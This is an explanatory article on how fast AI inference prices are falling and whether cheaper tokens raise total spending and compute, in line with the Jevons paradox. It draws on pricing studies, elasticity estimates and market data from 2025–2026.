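# Is AI becoming "too cheap to meter"? Falling inference prices and the Jevons paradox

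## Where do the claims about cheap AI come from, and what do they predict?

The cost of an answer of a given quality from an AI language model has fallen steeply during the 2020s. Some people in the industry expect the fall to continue until AI is "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the early years of nuclear power. Others expect cheaper AI to increase use so much that total consumption of chips and electricity rises. They cite the Jevons paradox, an argument that an English economist made about coal in 1865. The first prediction is about the price of each answer, while the second is about the total resources used.

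### How sellers charge for AI

Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer, while training is the long computation that creates the model. Software companies mostly buy inference through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the model, and they pay by the token. A token is the smallest unit of text the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output text.

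OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charges $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for its o1 model, according to its *o1* page. A request with 2,000 input tokens, roughly three pages of text, and 500 output tokens would cost 6 cents, split evenly between input and output. A company that makes a million such requests would owe $60,000. The real bill would be higher because o1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it replies, and OpenAI charges for those tokens too.

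### Strauss's phrase and Altman's

In a 1954 speech to American science writers, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great regional famines and a much longer human lifespan.

Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that Strauss meant fusion, which the Atomic Energy Commission was researching in secret, and not the fission reactors that utilities later built. Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no support for this in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission throughout. A few days later, when radio reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), Strauss repeated the forecast and compared electricity with water, which he said was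 already too cheap to meter.

A household without a water meter still pays a flat charge for water, because one more bathful costs the supplier too little to be worth counting. Strauss's forecast was likewise about the cost of an extra unit, and utility executives attacked it on that point. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, so even free fuel would have left the plant and the wires to pay for. Households still buy electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (Terzic, 2018) says the promise "has so far gone unfulfilled". Strauss had, however, warned the science writers that he was speaking for himself and that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions".

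Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was applying the phrase to AI by July 2025. He told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that the industry looked "about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'", and claimed that the cost of a unit of intelligence was falling more than tenfold a year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). He also described a coding task that would once have taken an expert days, but that a model had done in five minutes for "less than a dollar's worth of compute tokens". The task was cheap, but the model's use was still metered, because the price depended on counting tokens.

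### DeepSeek and the return of Jevons

Cheap AI had already frightened investors six months before that speech. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone could download. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of o1's rates (DeepSeek, 2025). At those prices, the six-cent request would have cost about a fifth of a cent. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, which scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both models' results, according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1* by the research group Epoch AI. DeepSeek's current small model, V4.1-Flash, costs $0.15 per million fresh input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak hours, and double that at peak, according to Franzen (2026) in VentureBeat.

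R1 also looked cheap to make. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of under $6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on. Epoch AI judged that figure plausible as the cost of chip time for the training run, excluding experiments and salaries.

On Monday 27 January, investors sold technology shares. Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 13% before the market opened, and that by early afternoon Microsoft was down 3.8%, Alphabet 3.3% and Meta 3.1%. Nvidia lost some $600 billion in market value that day, according to Markman (2026) in *The Jevons Paradox*, an investor newsletter. In Markman's account, the sellers reasoned that more efficient AI would mean less demand for chips, data centres and power.

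Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered on social media the same day. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that as AI became more efficient, its use would "skyrocket". Two days later, on Microsoft's earnings call (Microsoft, 2025), he gave this as a reason to keep building, saying that greater efficiency would bring "exponentially more demand".

Nadella had a commercial stake in the question. Microsoft rents out computing through its Azure cloud business, and it had just reported $22.6 billion of capital spending in a single quarter. It also stood to earn money from R1, which it added to its catalogue of models on the day of the call. Nadella said falling token prices were "all good news" for a company like Microsoft, Computer Weekly reported.

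The claim could be right even though it comes from an interested party. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said on the call that demand for Azure's AI services exceeded capacity, which is some evidence that customers wanted more. But unmet demand at the old price is weak evidence of how much more people will buy at a lower one. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) called the notion that demand would soar as far as the big technology companies needed "at best, questionable". It also warned that competition from firms like DeepSeek could eat up the profits even if demand did soar.

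### What Jevons argued

In a chapter of *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would lead England to burn more coal. English leaders had begun to fear that the country would run out, and some people hoped that efficiency would stretch the supply. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) explains his reasoning. A better engine gets more work out of each lump of coal, so the work becomes cheaper. Owners then run their engines for longer, and people use steam for things that did not pay before, such as draining deeper mines and driving trains and ships. Cheaper power also helps industry as a whole grow, which increases coal use further. In ironmaking, Jevons thought, the growing number of furnaces would "more than make up for the diminished consumption of each".

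Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a column by an economist, separates two claims in the Jevons argument. The first is that extra use always offsets some of the coal saved by a more efficient engine. The second is that extra use can offset more than the whole saving, so that coal consumption rises, but the reasoning doesn't guarantee this. On the column's reading, Nadella's post, which applied the argument to chips, was a warning against assuming that efficiency must cut demand for them, a much weaker claim than a forecast that demand will rise.

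Economists took up the argument again in the 1970s, during the oil crisis. They now use the term "rebound effect" for the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. Suppose a new car burns half as much fuel per mile. If its owner drives the same distance as before, fuel use falls by 50%. If the owner drives 20% further, fuel use falls by only 40%, so the rebound is 20%. If the owner drives twice as far, fuel use doesn't fall at all, and the rebound is 100%. The Jevons paradox holds only when the rebound is more than 100%, which means total fuel use rises.

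The Jevons paradox seldom seems to hold in modern energy markets. Planet Money reports that most economists who study the matter closely find fairly small rebounds in energy use, though some disagree. The journalist David Owen pointed to refrigerators, which spread into hotel rooms and petrol stations as they grew more efficient. Tim Harford replied that British energy consumption per person had fallen by a third within his lifetime. Neither observation isolates the effect of efficiency, since incomes and industries changed over the same decades.

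When something gets cheaper, the effect on jobs depends a good deal on how much more of it people want. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, contrasts farmers with pilots. Machinery made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, and the share of American workers in farming fell from 40% around 1900 to under 2%. When jets made flying cheap, people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots.

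### What a price cut does to use, spending and compute

The price elasticity of demand, *e*, puts a number on that difference. It is the percentage rise in use that a 1% fall in price causes. If *e* is the same at every price, then

Q = A·P^(−e)

where Q is the number of tokens that customers use, P is the price of a token, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are and how many people have learned to use them. Spending is price times quantity:

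P·Q = A·P^(1−e)

If the price falls tenfold and A stays constant, use rises by a factor of 10^e and spending changes by a factor of 10^(e−1). Customers therefore spend less if the elasticity e is below 1, the same amount if it is exactly 1, and more if it is above 1.

Total compute, meaning the chips and processing time that AI uses, is the number of tokens times the compute each token needs. How a price cut affects it depends on why the price fell. If the price fell tenfold because engineers found a way to produce each token with a tenth of the compute, and sellers passed the saving on, total compute changes in proportion to spending. If sellers only accepted thinner margins, each token needs as much compute as before, and total compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens used.

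| Elasticity | Tokens used | Spending | Total compute, if each token needs a tenth as much | Total compute, if sellers only cut margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.32 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |

The column for more efficient tokens corresponds to Jevons's engines. With an elasticity of 0.5, an expected saving of 90% shrinks to 68%, so rebound cancels about a quarter of the expected saving. The paradox begins when elasticity exceeds 1.

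R1 is an awkward example of the Jevons paradox. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell close to cost, though it allowed that R1 might also be somewhat more efficient. If the whole market had moved from o1's prices to R1's, with an elasticity of 0.5, token use would have risen about fivefold. Total compute would then have fallen to about a fifth of its former level if the gap came entirely from efficiency, but risen fivefold if it came entirely from margins. So if Epoch AI was right about the margins, which it was judging from outside both companies, R1's low price was no reason to expect lower demand for chips, and Nadella could have said so without invoking Jevons. This calculation does not address the separate worry about R1's low training cost.

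DeepSeek's prices have since changed for both kinds of reason. In August 2026 it raised the peak price of output from its V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens, "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). That sounds like a company rationing scarce capacity, and the explanation doesn't suggest that tokens had become harder to produce. Four weeks later it replaced the model with V4.1-Flash and lowered prices because the new design cost less to serve. DeepSeek (2026) reported that the store of already-read text, which a model keeps in fast memory while it works, took up a quarter of the space it had before. The off-peak price of output fell only from $0.66 to $0.60, still more than double the rate before August.

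Cheaper chips also make tokens cheaper. Nadella told investors that each hardware generation had typically more than doubled the amount of inference a dollar bought, and that software had brought more than a tenfold gain with each generation of models. A cheaper chip doesn't reduce the number of calculations behind a token, so its effect on electricity use depends on how much power it draws for each calculation.

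People who invoke Jevons about AI may therefore be claiming that customers will use more tokens, that they will spend more money, or that AI will use more compute and energy. Token use rises at any elasticity above zero, and that is all Nadella literally claimed in his post. Spending rises only if elasticity is above 1. The same is true of compute if prices fall because of efficiency gains, but a much lower elasticity is enough if they fall because sellers accept smaller margins. Microsoft's shareholders needed spending to rise, and Nvidia's needed compute use to rise.

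These claims are easy to confuse. In the week of the DeepSeek sell-off, analysts at Bank of America cited the Jevons paradox as grounds for expecting companies to use more AI. *Why DeepSeek is great news for Microsoft and software stocks* (McKenna, 2025) reports that a second note from the bank warned that Oracle, which rents out AI chips, might suffer if customers could get by with much less computing power. AI use could rise while demand for computing power fell if the elasticity were between 0 and 1, but then the Jevons paradox would not hold for chips.

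Altman's phrase fits best if the elasticity is below 1. Each price cut then shrinks the total bill, and sellers may eventually find that counting tokens isn't worth the trouble. If the elasticity is above 1, the bill grows as the price falls, which gives both buyers and sellers more reason to keep metering use.

The elasticity is hard to measure because A also changes over time. Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold while use rises 32-fold. The elasticity could be 1.5, or it could be 0.5 if better models also raised demand tenfold at any given price. Spending rises 3.2-fold in both cases, but in the second, the price cut alone would have reduced it by about two-thirds.

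## How fast is the price of AI falling?

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and its release of GPT-4o in mid-2024.

Sam Altman's example, a 150-fold drop in price from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in about 16 months, works out at more than fortyfold a year, not the tenfold he claimed. It doesn't seem to match GPT-4o's price either. In a price table compiled by Epoch AI, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch and GPT-4o cost $7.50, a fivefold drop in 14 months, or about fourfold a year. Altman was probably thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released two months later at $0.26, 144 times less than GPT-4. But the mini wasn't clearly at GPT-4's level, since it did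 better at maths but worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

Researchers usually hold quality constant by choosing a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and tracking the lowest price of any available model that reaches it, called the fixed-capability price. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated this price per million tokens for six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 had scored 33%. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. On Epoch AI's trend line, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores Epoch AI tracked, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but it warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

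The price per token does not reflect how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use many. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain conceded that the 2025 estimate did not account for this. He added that the estimate was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, which happens when test questions leak into models' training data.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the cost of achieving a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates the cost of taking the whole test by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used, and includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition maths and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real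 software bugs. The paper summarises this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its margin of error ranges from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

The same team tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can host one, so competition should keep its price close to cost, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. Open-weight prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the science test and 4.7 on the maths test. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.4. The team credits the remaining factor of about three to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data, designs that run only part of the network for each token, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. On the maths test, prices across the whole market fell much faster than open-weight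 prices, which the team takes as a sign that sellers of closed models were losing their markups.

The threefold figure depends a good deal on which models it includes. Across all the open-weight models in the data, including those that an earlier model had already beaten, the cost of the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year before adjusting for cheaper chips, and the margin of error includes no fall at all.

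*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study done with Emberson at Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. The cheapest option could be a different model, or the same model with less reasoning or a smaller token allowance. From 2023, the cost fell about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

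The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost falls 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Much of the disagreement between headline rates may therefore come from which scores each team chose.

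In Roodman and Bye's own example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an estimated $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest current-generation model in the summer of 2026, did as well for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold fall, or roughly 90-fold a year, which is about seven times their average rate. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives its release date as 16 April. The January date is when o3-mini was released, so they may have priced that model instead.

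Some of that fall came from a pricing decision. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*), to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026), a software developer's blog. At that price $0.0004 buys at most about 330 output tokens, so Luna must have answered after very little reasoning. OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains. One was a rewrite of its core code, largely by GPT-5.6 Sol, that cut the cost of serving models by 20%, which isn't enough to pay for the price cut by itself. OpenAI described other savings in the models and in how it runs them, but it didn't give customers a breakdown that would show whether it also accepted a lower profit margin.

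Altman's tenfold rate is therefore about right if "a given level of AI" means a benchmark score and the buyer always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it.

### The whole price list

The price of a fixed level of capability can fall because one company launches a cheap, good model, even if other sellers don't cut their prices. To measure prices across the market, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, uses a price index like those that statistical agencies use to measure inflation. The index draws on 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models.

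The simplest index tracks each model's price from month to month. By this measure, prices fell about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms) between January 2025 and July 2026. But AI companies usually offer better value by launching new models rather than by cutting the prices of old ones. If a company sells a model for $10 and a year later launches one twice as good for the same price, the index stays flat even though buyers get more for their money.

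Zhu allows for this with a second index, which adjusts for quality. It comes from the regression

log p = α + βθ + δₜ

where p is a model's list price in month t, and θ is its capability, a single number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. β measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. δₜ is then the price level in month t for a model of constant capability. It fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline came from better models selling at about the old prices.

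The fall also came in steps, with half of the total change happening in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano entered the index. Zhu's central estimate for January to July 2026 is that the quality-adjusted price rose 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The index stops in July, so it doesn't include the round of price cuts that followed.

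| Estimate | What it follows | Period | What $100 of AI costs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token at a given score | Three years to March 2025 | $0.11 to $11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of taking a test, at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | $10 to $20 |
| Roodman | Cheapest route to a given score | From 2023 | $8 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | $60 |
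| Zhu, not adjusted | Each model's own list price | January 2025 to July 2026 | $93 |

The $8 and $60 answers differ because Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including models that few people may still buy, while Roodman follows only the best bargain. For 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 7-fold during 2025 when each model counted equally, and about 22-fold when models were weighted by use. That sample is small and comes from one marketplace, so it can't be used to reliably correct estimates for the rest of the market.

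Tracking only the cheapest models doesn't explain the whole gap between Roodman's and Zhu's estimates. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a capability threshold, and it fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Changes in the number of tokens used per answer probably explain some of the rest. If a new model answers a question with a tenth as many tokens, at half the price per token, the answer costs a twentieth as much, but a token price index falls only by half. Roodman's measure includes both savings. Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one summer, and the results were too uncertain to show whether the price rose or fell. Roodman's period also starts two years earlier, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that prices fell unusually fast when the market was new.

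All of these estimates except the 7% rely on benchmark scores, so contamination could distort them. A model trained on a benchmark's questions scores above its real ability. To look for signs of this, Zhu checked whether the ten benchmarks that tie older and newer models to the same scale worked differently for models released in different years. The check was possible for nine of them, and six worked differently. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

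Zhu then reran the analysis without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price fall shrank from 40% a year to 29%, and its margin of error now included no fall at all. Under two other ways of handling errors in the scores, the estimate shrank from 53% and 59% to about 30%. The price estimates changed more than the ranking because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on their order. For example, if a new model costs the same as the old one, the measured price cut depends entirely on how much better the new one is.

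A related problem could make the fixed-capability estimates overstate the fall in price. A cheap new model that has seen the test questions can reach the chosen score without matching the older model's ability. Zhu's audit tested a different method, so it doesn't show how large this error is. But it is a reason to treat the 13-fold figure as the fall in the price of reaching a test score. A company may see a smaller fall on its own tasks.

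### Why the best models cost more to run

The price of any fixed level of performance was falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Better scores came from larger models and longer reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much. The exact rates are very uncertain, because only seven models in their data ever had the top score on the science test, and only five on each of the other two.

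In July 2026, the best model sold at a premium. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, cost $1.04 per task on a broad set of benchmarks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about three times as much and scored 60 points to Sol's 59. The cost gap was smaller in coding. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs both sets of tests, found Sol about 40% cheaper per coding task than Fable 5, while OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) put Sol's cost at less than half of Fable 5's. By Artificial Analysis's figures, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra matched Fable 5's coding score for about a quarter of the cost.

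Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that rising costs could hold back AI agents. By his estimate, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work replaced on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 per hour, more than a human would have, and failed half the time. Ord argues that these high costs will last because of how models have improved. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tasks, has helped largely by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

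In the Epoch AI essay, Denain replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best in the world when they came out, which can't show how the cost of a task changes afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Denain estimated that the cost of a given task generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

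He cautioned that very small models may never make good general agents, however well companies distil them, and that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Even so, the reply seems right for a task that stays the same. A company that has automated its invoicing can wait for the price to drop. The reply applies less well to a company that moves on to harder tasks each time a better model appears, because its costs could keep rising as Ord describes.

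### What buyers paid in 2026

The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, so it depends on which of these buyers is more common. It rises when customers move to more expensive models, even if no seller raises a price.

The LLM Token Expenditure Index, published by Silicon Data, a company that tracks the AI market, measures the average price of tokens, not total spending on them. Its values are in dollars per million tokens. *The AI boom has a new complication*, an Axios article (Phillips, 2026), describes it as a price weighted by volume, while *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, a post on an investment professionals' forum (Salas), describes it as an average price weighted by expenditure. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026), cited the index in June 2026 as evidence that spending on language models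 had doubled since late 2025. The index actually showed that the average price per token had doubled. Spending may well have doubled too, but calculating it would also require knowing how many tokens customers bought.

The index is evidence against the expectation that AI would get steadily cheaper in practice. The average price doubled over a period when the price of any given level of performance was supposed to be falling severalfold a year, most likely because buyers were moving to better models.

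Phillips reports that the index peaked at $2.07 in late May 2026 and had fallen below $1 by 22 October, a drop of 54%. A second index, from the corporate spending management company Ramp, covers what its business customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It was down 48% from a February peak of $1.22. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, written earlier in the fall, gives a slightly different peak, $1.15 in March, and a price of $0.68.

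People in the market gave Phillips several reasons, including customers sending routine work to cheaper open-weight models and price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had noticed a split in June between a few technology companies that could afford the best models and everyone else, who made do with "everyday" AI. Ramp's index excludes open-weight models, so they can't have lowered it directly. Ramp found that, among the models the index covers, the growth was in cheaper ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series.

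Agents also lower the average price per token through caching. An agent calls a model many times on the same task, and each call repeats most of the text from earlier calls. The seller can store its work on that text and charge much less for processing it again. Suppose fresh tokens cost $1 per million and cached tokens cost 10 cents. If the cached share of a customer's tokens rises from zero to 80%, the average price falls from $1 to 28 cents, although neither price has changed. The customer's bill may have gone up, because an agent that resends the same text 50 times uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once.

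## Do people spend more on AI when it gets cheaper?

Google has reported processing about 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Use grew 330-fold in two years, though growth slowed from about 50-fold in the first year to under sevenfold in the second. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the first and last figures, and *Jevons or Bust*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, gives the middle one.

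The series covers all of Google's products, so it includes tokens that people used for free or under a flat subscription. Tokens passing through Google's API, where customers normally pay by the token, rose 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a minute, according to Dubach.

People use more AI than they did when it was expensive. But a price cut raises spending only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, and growth in use alone isn't enough to show that it is.

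### Why growth in use is not an elasticity

The venture capitalist Tunguz put the elasticity at 4.3 in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026). He used data from Ramp, whose business customers had increased their token use 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, and gave the fall in price as 43%. Dividing the logarithm of the rise in use by the logarithm of the fall in price does give 4.3.

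However, the three figures are inconsistent. If use rose 11.1-fold and spending rose 4.7-fold, the average price paid must have fallen 58%, and the same calculation then gives 2.8.

Neither number is a true elasticity, because the calculation attributes the whole rise in use to the lower price, ignoring any effect of better models or new customers. Ramp's totals are equally consistent with an elasticity of 1. In that case, the 58% price fall would have raised use about 2.4-fold and left spending unchanged, and other changes would have multiplied both use and spending by 4.7.

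The answer also depends on which measure of price is used. The 4.6-fold rise in Google's API use implies an elasticity of 0.6 under Roodman's estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, but 3.0 under Zhu's estimate that quality-adjusted list prices fell 40% a year. Dubach makes a similar comparison and concedes that it "proves nothing by itself", since Google doesn't sell its tokens at fixed-capability prices.

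Another problem with the average price paid, which Tunguz used, is that it depends partly on what buyers do. If a company replaces a chatbot with an agent that uses ten times as many tokens, and caching lowers its average price from $1 to 28 cents per million tokens, the calculation would give an elasticity of 1.8 even though no seller has changed a price.

### Comparing sellers of the same model

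A better estimate needs a price that changes while the quality of the product stays the same. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. More than 20 companies host some of the open-weight models on OpenRouter, at different prices. The study compared how token sales and prices varied from day to day across hosts of the same model. Because the model was the same, improvements in it couldn't explain why one host's sales grew relative to another's.

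The estimated elasticity was just above 1, and the team concluded that there was "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects", at least in the short run. The estimate is for a single host, which gains some customers from other hosts of the same model when it cuts its price. If every host cut its price at once, none of them could gain customers this way, which suggests that the elasticity for the whole market is below 1. Two members of the team work at Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon, and both companies would profit from the opposite finding.

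The team warns that it couldn't fully separate cause from effect. If a host cuts its price because business is slow, the cut will appear to have had little effect. The estimate also leaves out chatbot subscriptions, and it probably reflects open-weight models more than closed ones, which few companies are allowed to host.

I would expect a much higher elasticity between sellers of the same thing.

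If customers are slow even to change hosts, a few days of data can't show how much more AI they would use after a year of lower prices, since developers don't redesign a product in response to a brief price drop.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, covers a longer period, from August 2025 to February 2026. Most sellers launch a model at one price and leave it there, so changes in a model's own price made up only 0.02% of the price variation in the data, too little to estimate how price affects use. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into tiers, such as flagship and value, and estimated how use of each group responded to its average price.

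Lisk estimated an elasticity of 0.78, assuming that OpenRouter's recorded use was half of the potential market. Assuming two-thirds instead raised the estimate to 1.10. Whether the estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on the size of the potential market, which nobody has observed.

### A 90% discount

The closest thing to an experiment came in the summer of 2026, when two of OpenAI's three new GPT-5.6 models were discounted by half on OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, the offer ran from 27 July to 14 August and covered Luna, the smallest model, and Terra, the middle one. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. With both cuts, OpenRouter's customers paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra than before the offer. Sol, the flagship, stayed at full price.

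OpenRouter published the change in daily use. The spending and elasticity figures below are calculated from that change, assuming the deeper discounts applied for the whole period.

| Model | Price cut | Tokens used | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.14 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

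The deeper discounts did not apply on the first three of the 19 days, so spending on Luna probably rose somewhat more than 1.4-fold. If customers had used Luna the same amount every day of the offer, spending would have risen about 2.3-fold.

Comparison with Sol helps rule out newness as the cause of the surge. New models often gain users quickly, but all three launched on 9 July, so Sol's use should have jumped as well if newness were the cause. The comparison is imperfect because some customers may have switched from Sol to the two discounted models.

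Demand for Luna can grow without demand for AI growing, however. Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and about three-quarters of that gain in share came from other companies' models. A developer who moves a job from a rival's model to a discounted Luna adds to spending on Luna but may well reduce total spending. The rivals' token counts still rose slightly overall, so some of the use of Terra and Luna may have been new. OpenRouter's figures don't show how fast the rivals would have grown without the discounts.

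When the offer ended, the price of both models doubled, yet total daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. Only about 32% of the customers who had used the models at a discount were still using them, so OpenRouter inferred that those who stayed were much heavier users than is typical. Perhaps they had tested the models while they were cheap and then moved their regular work over. If so, a short study of a price cut would miss part of the response.

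### Flat spending in late 2026

During 2025, OpenRouter customers seem to have spent their savings from lower prices on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, so spending grew about as fast as token use.

That changed in 2026. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, as the average price fell 83%, according to an OpenRouter analysis reported in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. In the last four weeks, use was 39% higher than in the previous four, but spending didn't grow.

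Kedrosky (2026), in the sceptical investment newsletter *Chart of the Day*, described the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero". However, OpenRouter's figure was still above 1, the level above which lower prices increase total spending.

Even so, flat spending may mean the true elasticity is below 1. If use rose 39% and spending stayed level, the average price fell 28%. If better models and new customers would have raised use by 10% over those weeks without any price change, the elasticity was only about 0.7. This assumes that sellers' price cuts caused the fall in the average price. If customers were switching to cheaper models to save money, the calculation doesn't measure their response to a price cut, though sellers still earned no more from the extra use.

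OpenRouter's data leaves out subscriptions, free models, purchases made directly from AI companies, and customers who bring their own API keys. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, who can easily switch models.

Ramp found much the same thing among a different group, businesses that buy from OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips reported in October that their spending on tokens was flat in August and September while their use kept rising. Ramp's economist said this had never happened before in its data. In Ramp's next monthly update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak, while the average price per token fell 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by nearly 30% in a month.

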